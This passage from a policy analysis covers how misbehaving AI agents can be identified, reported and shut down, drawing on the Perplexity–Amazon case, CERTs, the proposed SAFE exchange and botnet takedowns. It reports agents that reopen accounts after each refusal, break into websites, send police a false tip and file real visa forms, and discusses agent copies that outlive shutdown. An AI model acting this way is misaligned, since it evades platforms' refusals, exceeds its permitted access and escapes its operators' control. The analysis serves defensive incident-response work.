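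On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, basing its reasoning on how the Assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's own computer carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word as meaning a person. It reasoned that the Assistant was a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

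The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's position, welcomed the decision as a win for independent journalism and research, which also rely on tools that automate a user's access.

The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the case continues. The court limited its holding to these two hacking laws and the facts before it. It acknowledged that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly. That could matter for ChatGPT Agent, which browses from a computer that OpenAI hosts.

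The court also did not say that Amazon must admit agents that won't identify themselves. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). A site can therefore still write a rule against unidentified agents into its contract with customers, though the court did not decide how far such a rule would be enforceable or against whom. Goldman asks whether this leaves Perplexity's users exposed to claims from Amazon. He says people could face serious liability if they had to check every site's terms before using an agent, but he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that sites need to be able to turn away hostile visitors.

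Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's Muse from its shop and showing customers a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon's objections include that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

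Meta's first signed requests appeared about three weeks later. Whether or not the block prompted them, a signature would resolve only one of Amazon's objections. Amazon also wants agents to respect a shop's decision not to take part, and Meta had already declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse. If Muse signed every request, Amazon could block it more reliably. Developers therefore have little reason to identify their agents to a site that intends to refuse them. Bulk senders accepted authentication because it usually got their mail delivered, and mail without it stopped arriving. Site owners who want agents to sign will probably have to offer a similar benefit, such as higher limits or fewer tests to keep out bots.

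### The weekend with signatures

The scheduling agent sends most of its messages by email, which neither web design covers. In version one, the firm has probably set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, so its unwanted messages pass every check. The agent may not count as a bulk sender. If it sends 30,000 of its messages by email, that is about 11,600 a day, and over 40% would have to go to personal Gmail accounts to reach Google's bulk-sender threshold. But Gmail can verify that the mail comes from the firm's domain and count complaints against that domain. Three complaints per thousand messages to Gmail users are enough to reach the 0.3% limit. Gmail can then filter the domain's mail even if the agent moves to another server.

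A signature would help on the forum and the code host if the firm's software added one to every request. The software should add it after the model has chosen an action, so that the model cannot leave it out. If the agent opened a new account after a block, the forum would see the same web address behind it and could refuse the account immediately. The code host could do the same, but only after it had noticed the abuse itself. Each site could also set an advance limit of 20 messages a day for agents it doesn't know. The signature would make that limit enforceable, and the firm's failed counter would matter much less.

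In version two, the operator buys a domain, sets up all three email standards and passes the same checks. When Gmail begins to filter the domain, the operator buys another. On the forum, the operator can sign with a new web address after each block or leave requests unsigned, as most human visitors do. The signature prevents this operator from posing as the scheduling firm's agent, but the forum otherwise has to rely on strict limits for all newcomers, including people who have just joined to ask a question.

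Anonymous endorsements would make new identities more expensive. Suppose the forum lets each endorsed agent send 50 messages a day, and the anchor charges $100 per endorsement. The weekend covers parts of four days, so one endorsement allows 200 messages. To send 10,000 messages, the operator would need 50 endorsements. These would cost $5,000, or 50 cents a message, compared with less than a cent when the operator needs only a new server. This works only if the forum also limits visitors without an endorsement.

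However, the operator could spread the messages across more sites, because one endorsement is valid at any number of them and each applies its own limit. At 200 forums with the same rule, a single $100 endorsement would cover all 40,000 messages. No forum would receive more than 50 in a day, and none could tell that the others were dealing with the same agent.

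## CERTs and the sharing of incidents

An agent that spreads its messages across many forums is easier to spot if somebody collects the forums' reports. A CERT, or computer emergency response team, does this for security incidents. It receives and checks reports, passes them to people who can act, coordinates responses that involve several organisations, and advises on repairs. Each team serves a constituency, which may be a university, a company or a whole country. CERT is a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University, so many teams call themselves computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) instead.

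Most CERTs cannot give orders to anyone outside their own organisation. *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998) asks every team to publish what authority it has over its constituency, because this varies so much. A company's own team may be able to disconnect a machine, but a national team usually has to persuade the machine's owner to do so. India's national team, however, can demand information, and since 2022 it has required organisations to report incidents within six hours.

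| Body | What it takes reports about | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse desk | One company's own customers | Suspend the customer |
| CERT | Incidents that affect or involve its constituency | Verify, warn, advise and ask |
| Regulator | Companies that may have broken a law it enforces | Demand records and impose fines |
| ISAC | Threats to members in one industry | Pass warnings between members |

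In an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), member organisations from one sector, such as banking or electricity, tell each other about attacks they would not want to announce in public. The US government asked industries to form ISACs in 1998.

### The Morris worm and the first teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing passwords. To limit its spread, Morris made each new copy check whether another was already running on the machine. But he feared that administrators would block the program by faking a running copy, so he made one copy in seven keep running whatever the check found. That ratio was far too high, and dozens of copies built up on machines and slowed them to a halt. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US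 government, put the number of infected computers at up to 6,000, perhaps a tenth of the internet.

Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until too late, according to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart and had fixes within about a day, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and couldn't receive the fixes by email. The auditors concluded in 1989 that the internet lacked a focal point for dealing with security problems that crossed networks.

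Within weeks of the Morris worm in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon to set up a permanent coordination centre, now called CERT/CC, with a 24-hour phone line. Other organisations founded teams for their own users. In October 1989 another worm spread through NASA's network, and the teams had trouble working together because of different time zones, languages and procedures. The following year they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of member teams in about a hundred countries. FIRST has no authority over its members, but existing members must vouch for a new one, so a team can call a member it doesn't know in another country and expect to be taken seriously.

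### Sharing a weakness before attackers learn of it

CERTs also handle flaws that nobody has exploited yet. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. If the maker doesn't reply, or the same flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can ask CERT/CC to contact the companies. CERT/CC generally publishes the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a fix is ready. It cannot force a company to fix anything, but the deadline gives the company a reason to act before its customers learn of the flaw.

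People discussing a flaw need to know that they mean the same one. Security products used to give the same flaw different names. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, began assigning shared numbers under the name Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Heartbleed flaw, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. Hundreds of companies and other bodies can now assign numbers for the products they cover.

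Sensitive reports usually carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains. TLP:RED restricts a report to the people in the conversation. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version limits sharing to colleagues. TLP:GREEN allows circulation within the security community but not publication, and TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to share. No law enforces the labels, but a team that ignores them stops receiving reports.

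### Whether notices get things fixed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic, that let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the news broke on 7 April 2014. Big sites patched quickly, but patching nearly stopped after about two weeks, with around 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular still vulnerable.

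Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers looked up abuse contacts for the networks of the remaining vulnerable servers and emailed a randomly chosen half. Eight days later, the patching rate was 39.5% in the emailed group and 26.8% in the group that had not yet been emailed. The email raised patching by nearly half, even though newspapers around the world had already covered the flaw.

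A second experiment tested whether reporting through a CERT helps. Frank Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about exposed industrial controllers, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They sent some reports to the network's WHOIS contact, some to national CERTs and some to US-CERT, the US government's team at the time. Writing directly to the WHOIS contact, with full details in the message, worked best. Even so, most of those contacts took no action, many repairs were only partial, and repeat messages had no further effect. Vasek and Moore had found much the same about detail and repetition in their malware notices.

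The result is evidence against sending reports through a CERT when the owner's address is already public. The CERT adds another queue, and the researchers could see only whether a machine was fixed, not what each CERT had done with the report. The result is less informative when the victim doesn't know whom to contact, as when the vendor behind a hosted agent is unknown.

### Where the system is fragile

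A few funders support much of this work. On 15 April 2025 a letter leaked in which MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that MITRE's US government contract would run out the next day. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that paid for the programme, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation to end CVE's dependence on one government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of vulnerabilities a month later. CISA also stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments that September, and lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (November 2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussions of President Trump's new task force on AI. Experts thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

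The volume of reports keeps growing. The CVE programme published identifiers for about 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, and the US database that adds severity ratings fell badly behind in early 2024. AI companies also have a backlog. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A CERT that received even a fraction of those could not verify them all, and forwarding unverified reports would only add to the abuse desks' queues.

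Companies may also keep quiet for fear of being sued. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. The act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), is due to lapse again on 11 December 2026. Even while it is in force, the act may only partly protect a company that reports its own agent's misconduct, because it covers information about threats and defences, and such a report is largely about the company's mistakes.

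Competition law is another worry, though companies disagree about how serious it is. Two US senators have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control and cyber threats. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't need an exemption to coordinate on safety.

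### SAFE, an exchange for agent incidents

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched a week earlier, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the aim as learning from failures without assigning blame. It argues that companies currently investigate incidents on their own and don't share what they learn.

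Members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* adds that some near misses would also count, and that intent would not matter. A company would still have to report an incident if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

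| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data it has credible reason to think exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on the repairs |

Members would also preserve evidence, which Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists as prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, model and safeguard versions, and a complete timeline. SAFE would look for recurring failures across many such records and turn them into tests or recommended settings. For instance, after several cases of agents accidentally reaching real systems, it might recommend that test environments block all outgoing connections except those on an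 approved list.

The proposal is modeled on aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before adding the reports to a database. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Nvidia's Justin Boitano also compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it records everything the agent does.

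But investigators read flight recorders after a crash, when the airline's name is already public. SAFE would combine that kind of detailed evidence with a promise of confidentiality borrowed from NASA's scheme, but without the protection from penalties that encourages pilots to report. The draft has no safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from legal consequences for what it discloses). TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A lawyer suing the company could ask for the same logs it had preserved for SAFE. Removing names would also protect companies less than it protects pilots, because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, while anyone could identify the company behind a report of an agent breaking into a well-known AI platform.

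Nvidia's staff told Axios that they had met very little resistance, because security teams are used to sharing information about threats. But these teams mostly share information about attacks by outsiders, and it is easier to share a criminal's IP address than an account of one's own failed safeguards.

The companies with the most to report had also stayed out. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) had reported a week earlier that Google was missing too. Without these companies, SAFE would receive reports about their agents mainly from victims, who don't have the logs. On 2 September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The move should ease fears that Nvidia would control the findings. That month the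 alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### What the law requires

Since members would join SAFE by choice, it could not replace a legal duty to report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). But those laws use essentially the same narrow definition, and no case of an agent breaking out of a test has clearly met it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold.

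The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the AI Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that it is not clear OpenAI had to report the break-in at all. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

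These duties also send the report to a regulator, which doesn't necessarily help the victim. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before reporting the breach. A CERT could at least have helped get the report to the right department. Australia has a national team that takes reports at any hour and is responsible for passing them on.

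A deadline that starts on discovery also doesn't limit how long discovery takes. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline, even though the police had by then held the false tip for more than two months.

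### Incidents without an attacker or a flaw

CERTs developed in response to intrusions, in which somebody breaks into a system. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices labelled TLP:CLEAR. It defines a different kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise limits the operator had set. An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

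In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. The website had no flaw to patch, so a CVE number would not apply. A CERT looking at the department's logs would have seen some incomplete forms.

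To deal with events like this, a response team would need several things most CERTs don't have. It would need contacts at each vendor who can find a session in the logs, suspend an account at night and preserve the records before they expire. It would also need a shared case number, much like a CVE, to link complaints from platforms where the same agent appears under different names. And it would want to know whether other customers' agents running the same model had done the same thing, because that would suggest a fault in the model that only the vendor could correct.

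The new terms don't have settled definitions either. The three agencies define near misses separately from incidents, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats them as a kind of incident. Two bodies using these different definitions would publish different incident totals for the same events.

### Extend the old teams or found a new one

CERT/CC has extended some of its work to AI and has had a team for AI security incidents since 2023. It also coordinated the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. Chips from several manufacturers had the flaw, so disclosure required negotiation among many parties, which CERT/CC has practised for decades. However, the case involved a product flaw rather than misconduct by an agent.

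US policy mostly favours building on existing incident response practices. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to add AI incidents to existing response plans (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST, the federal standards institute, held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's future work includes updating its main guide to incident response and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. Japan has also issued guidance on responding to AI incidents.

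The Action Plan also called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security with critical industries. In July 2026 the White House announced a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). A forum for small businesses would not belong to either, so neither would help it.

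The best argument for extending existing teams is that a victim often doesn't know what has attacked it. Hugging Face could tell that an agent was responsible but not whose it was, and many victims won't know even that much. They should not have to work out whether the intruder was a person or an agent before they can report it. Trust between teams has also taken decades to build, and a new body would start with none. Self-hosted agents strengthen the case. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a worm that adapted as it spread from device to device. No vendor could have switched it off. CERT/CC was founded to find such worms, analyse them and warn everyone about them.

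Advocates of a new body can argue that existing CERTs may lack the money and attention to handle agent incidents. CISA has fewer people and more reports than it had two years ago, and it could easily give these incidents low priority. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI companies, but the lead role would not restore the lost staff. CERTs also tend to be national, while one vendor's customers may be anywhere. A specialised centre could work full-time with a dozen large vendors and learn how to read their logs. However, the obvious funders would be those same vendors, and a centre that depended on them might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed them.

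On balance, it seems better to keep a single point of contact, with victims reporting to the CERT they already have. A small specialist team, perhaps inside CERT/CC, would keep the contacts at vendors and match reports from different countries. FIRST already offers a way for teams to find and vouch for each other. Reporting through a CERT adds an intermediary, which Frank Li and colleagues found unhelpful when the owner's address was public. It makes sense for hosted agents because the report needs to reach the vendor, whose address the victim usually doesn't know. If a server has a working abuse contact, the victim should also write to it directly.

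### The weekend with a CERT

Suppose the small-business forum reports the scheduling agent to its national CERT on a Friday evening. On its own, the report describes spam, and the officer on duty will handle any incident involving a hospital first. The report deserves more attention if the code host has also sent one, and both describe an account that reads each refusal and returns under a new name, and both give the same server address.

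In version one, the CERT can make the request that the forum was too small to make. It has the forum place a random code in its next refusal and asks the vendors to search for it. If the agent's vendor suspends the account at midnight, the agent will have sent about 3,900 messages rather than 40,000. The CERT can achieve this without giving orders because it knows whom to call and the vendor has reason to believe it.

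If the vendor were a member of SAFE and treated the new accounts as unauthorised access, its first report would be due the following Thursday, three days after the run would have ended on its own. The report could still help other vendors learn to watch for agents that open a new account after every refusal. The state laws and the EU's duty would not apply, because nobody died and the firm does not develop frontier models.

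In version two, the search of vendors' logs finds nothing. The CERT can call the hosting provider, or ask the national team in the provider's country to do it, which may get a faster answer than a stranger's complaint. It can also warn other forums and code hosts about the pattern before the operator's next server reaches them. If it labels the warning TLP:GREEN, hundreds of platforms can prepare, but the operator may see it through an account on one of them and tell the agent to wait a day before opening each new account. A TLP:AMBER warning is less likely to leak, but it will reach fewer platforms before the agent arrives.

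## Coordinated takedowns of botnets and the shutdown of agents

A CERT's warning helps other platforms prepare for an abuser, but it doesn't stop the abuser's servers. In a takedown, companies and authorities act together to remove the infrastructure the abuser depends on. They can disconnect the machines that control a botnet, take over the domains that infected computers contact for instructions, arrest its operators, and remove the malware from victims' computers. Large operations now combine these measures, but older cases show what each one achieves alone.

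### Disconnecting McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included fake pharmacies and the controllers of several botnets. Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints about the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed its evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet, and both cut it off. Six major botnets lost their controllers, and the infected machines stopped sending spam because they no longer received commands.

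Estimates of the worldwide drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries. The lowest figures probably came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists, which had already been stopping most botnet mail.

Four days after the disconnection, a reseller reconnected McColo through another network. That network cancelled the connection within hours, but in the meantime the bots had started sending spam again, because cutting off their controllers had left the machines infected.

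After the hosting provider McColo was shut down, spam returned to its earlier volume by the second half of March 2009, according to data from Google's email filtering service (Google, 2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery, although spam had fallen at first in 87% of the regions that sent it. Later disconnections had shorter effects. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went down and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). McColo's closure had such a large effect because many botnet controllers were hosted there. Google suspected that spammers were rebuilding in ways meant to survive another such closure (Hines, 2009, *Google*).

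### Redirecting Conficker's domains

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 random-looking domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list and needed to register only one domain to reach the machines.

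Defenders responded by registering the names first and pointing them to a sinkhole, a harmless server that receives traffic meant for the abuser's server. This cuts off the controller, and because the sinkhole logs the address of every machine that contacts it, it also shows where the infected machines are.

According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), one small company at first registered 500 Conficker domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 it met with ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several registries in Atlanta. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz volunteered to block the names. This alliance became the Conficker Working Group.

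The author's next version chose from 50,000 names a day under more than 100 domain endings, starting on 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and some country registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concluded that blocking names "does not scale". For example, if defenders missed one name in a million, their chance of blocking every name for a month would be about 99% at 250 names a day, but only 22% at 50,000.

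The working group's mistakes in March let the author update nearly a million machines, but after that it largely kept the author from controlling the botnet. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 of the working group's members, reports that they considered this their biggest success and not cleaning the infected machines their biggest failure.

Infected computers were difficult to clean because Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites. It also accepted only code digitally signed by its author, so the defenders could not use the domains they controlled to distribute a removal program.

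*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses almost six years of sinkhole logs to compare how quickly 62 countries cleaned up the Conficker worm. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. Several countries had national centres that worked with internet providers to notify customers and help them clean their computers. These centres had no visible effect on the rate of cleanup, although staff at the German centre said much of the country's response had come before it opened. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries.

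Asghari and colleagues suspected that some providers saw little reason to deal with infections in a botnet nobody controlled. But a machine that has been infected for years is probably vulnerable to other infections too, and the logs overlapped with infections by another botnet, GameOver Zeus.

### Removing Emotet from a distance

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. The authorities then used Emotet's update system to replace the malware on those computers with a version that contacted only police servers and deleted itself on 25 April.

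Unlike Conficker's opponents, the police did not have to find the machines' owners or persuade them to act. But their update changed software on computers around the world without the owners' consent, which a private company could not lawfully have done on its own. It also left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed. In November 2021, Emotet's operators began rebuilding it through computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot.

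Remote removal can also fail to reach enough machines. In late 2023 someone, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent a similar kill switch to Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other such devices. Mozi has no central server because its machines pass files and messages to each other. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later. Nobody seemed to be maintaining Mozi, but infected devices kept infecting others through old flaws that owners had never patched.

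### Five million names to stop two thousand

On 30 June 2014 Microsoft obtained a US court order giving it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service lets people reach a home computer or camera even when its IP address changes. Criminals were using some names under those domains to control two families of malware. Microsoft intended to block those names and let the rest work normally.

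Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume of queries after it seized No-IP's domains, No-IP said in iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure*. Nearly five million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million customer sites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover*. No-IP put the number of bad sites at about 2,000.

The digital rights group EFF agreed that the internet was better off without the botnets, but objected that Microsoft had not warned No-IP. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had not been knowingly involved.

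The judge had allowed a narrow measure, but its effects were very broad. A court could have prevented this only with evidence about the capacity of Microsoft's servers as well as about the malware.

### Services that come back

When police seize a criminal service, its paying customers may switch to a competitor or wait for it to return. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies this for "booters", websites that flood a target with junk traffic for a few dollars a month. Their users include teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, and they hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites. This gave them unusually good data but also made them participants in the operation they were evaluating.

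In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites returned, in a median of one day. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. The drop lasted at most about six weeks. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023. All of those booters returned, in a median of two days, and this second round of seizures had little effect on the number of attacks.

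British police had also set up fake booters that warned people who registered. Discussions on underground forums suggested that the whole campaign made users feel less safe and led some operators to quit. An earlier British campaign, which cost a few thousand pounds, had bought search advertisements telling potential customers that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while those elsewhere rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Police have since given more attention to customers, and The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) describes an April operation aimed at them.

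Operation Endgame shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. It is a series of police actions against malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a victim's network.

| Action | Servers taken down | Domains seized | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | About 650 | 20 arrest warrants and €3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
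| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Main suspect behind one program arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | 27 million sets of stolen data recovered |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | 681 hacked websites cleaned |

Officials called Operation Endgame's first action the biggest ever against ransomware (Fortune, 2024). A year later, the police were pursuing successor groups that had since appeared (SecuringIndustry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*). In June 2026 they disrupted StealC, a program that steals passwords (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). Five months later they took down another 102 StealC servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

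The table counts what the police seized. It does not show how many ransomware attacks the operation prevented, and a gang can replace a server quickly. The repeated actions may still be worthwhile if rebuilding slows the gangs down and loses them customers, as it did for the booters.

### What made a takedown last

Takedowns did the most damage when the abuser depended on something that defenders could control. Six botnets depended on McColo, and machines infected with Emotet accepted updates from the botnet's servers. If an abuser can reach the machines through several channels, defenders have to close them all at once, because the abuser can use any open channel to restore the others. In May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four of the Glassworm botnet's control channels at the same time, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products*. One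 of the channels used Google Calendar.

Acting in several countries at the same time takes legal preparation. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, brought the national authorities together to plan the June 2026 action. The effort against Conficker relied mostly on volunteers, which was quicker to arrange but left them with no way to satisfy a registry that demanded a court order.

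The recent operation against Sality combined these elements. Sality had infected computers since 2003 and, like Mozi, had no central server. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike used a sinkhole inside the botnet's network to isolate infected machines, while authorities in four countries acted against its domains. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports more than 15,000 infected machines. At its peak the botnet had as many as a million, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that Shadowserver is working with internet providers and CERTs to notify the machines' owners. It is too early to tell whether Sality will return.

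Emotet's takedown was probably the most complete of these, but the botnet still came back within ten months. A takedown can stop the harm for a while, but lasting results also depend on cleaning the infected machines and on whether the operators can still make money from the abuse.

### Switching off a hosted agent

A bot that loses contact with its controller still has its program and may keep following its last orders. An agent that runs on a vendor's hosted model, by contrast, needs a response from that model to choose each action. If the vendor closes the operator's account, the program on the operator's rented server can do little except report an error.

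The vendor of a hosted agent can do most of what a takedown requires. It is a single point of control, and its contract with the operator normally lets it suspend an account without a court order. There are usually no infected machines to clean. The vendor has to coordinate with other vendors only if the operator has accounts with several of them, as the operator in the matplotlib case did.

Vendors can also withdraw a whole model. This makes sense if a fault in the model is making many customers' agents misbehave in the same way. Withdrawing a model because of one customer's agent would cut off uninvolved customers, as the No-IP seizure did. Withdrawal may also be slow. OpenAI took nine days to shut down its own test models.

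### Self-hosted agents and copies

A self-hosted agent on one rented server is in a similar position to a botnet controller at McColo. The hosting provider can disconnect it, but the operator can start a copy elsewhere. If the agent runs an openly published model, the model's developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Copies of an agent spread over many machines would be harder to stop, and a sinkhole might not help. Machines infected with Conficker had to check for instructions, and defenders could intercept those requests. An agent that already has its model and instructions may not need to contact anyone. The Mozi botnet is a closer comparison because it kept running without a controller or maintainer.

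But Mozi runs on cheap household devices, while the most capable AI models need expensive chips. Far fewer machines could run one, and many of those belong to cloud companies that know their customers. This advantage for defenders will shrink as smaller models improve. The University of Toronto's experimental worm already ran on publicly available models.

If copies of an agent were on victims' computers, someone would also have to remove them. Police could remove Emotet because the malware accepted updates from servers they had seized. An agent might have no update system, and then responders would have to contact the computers' owners one at a time, which largely failed for Conficker.

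### Plans for losing control

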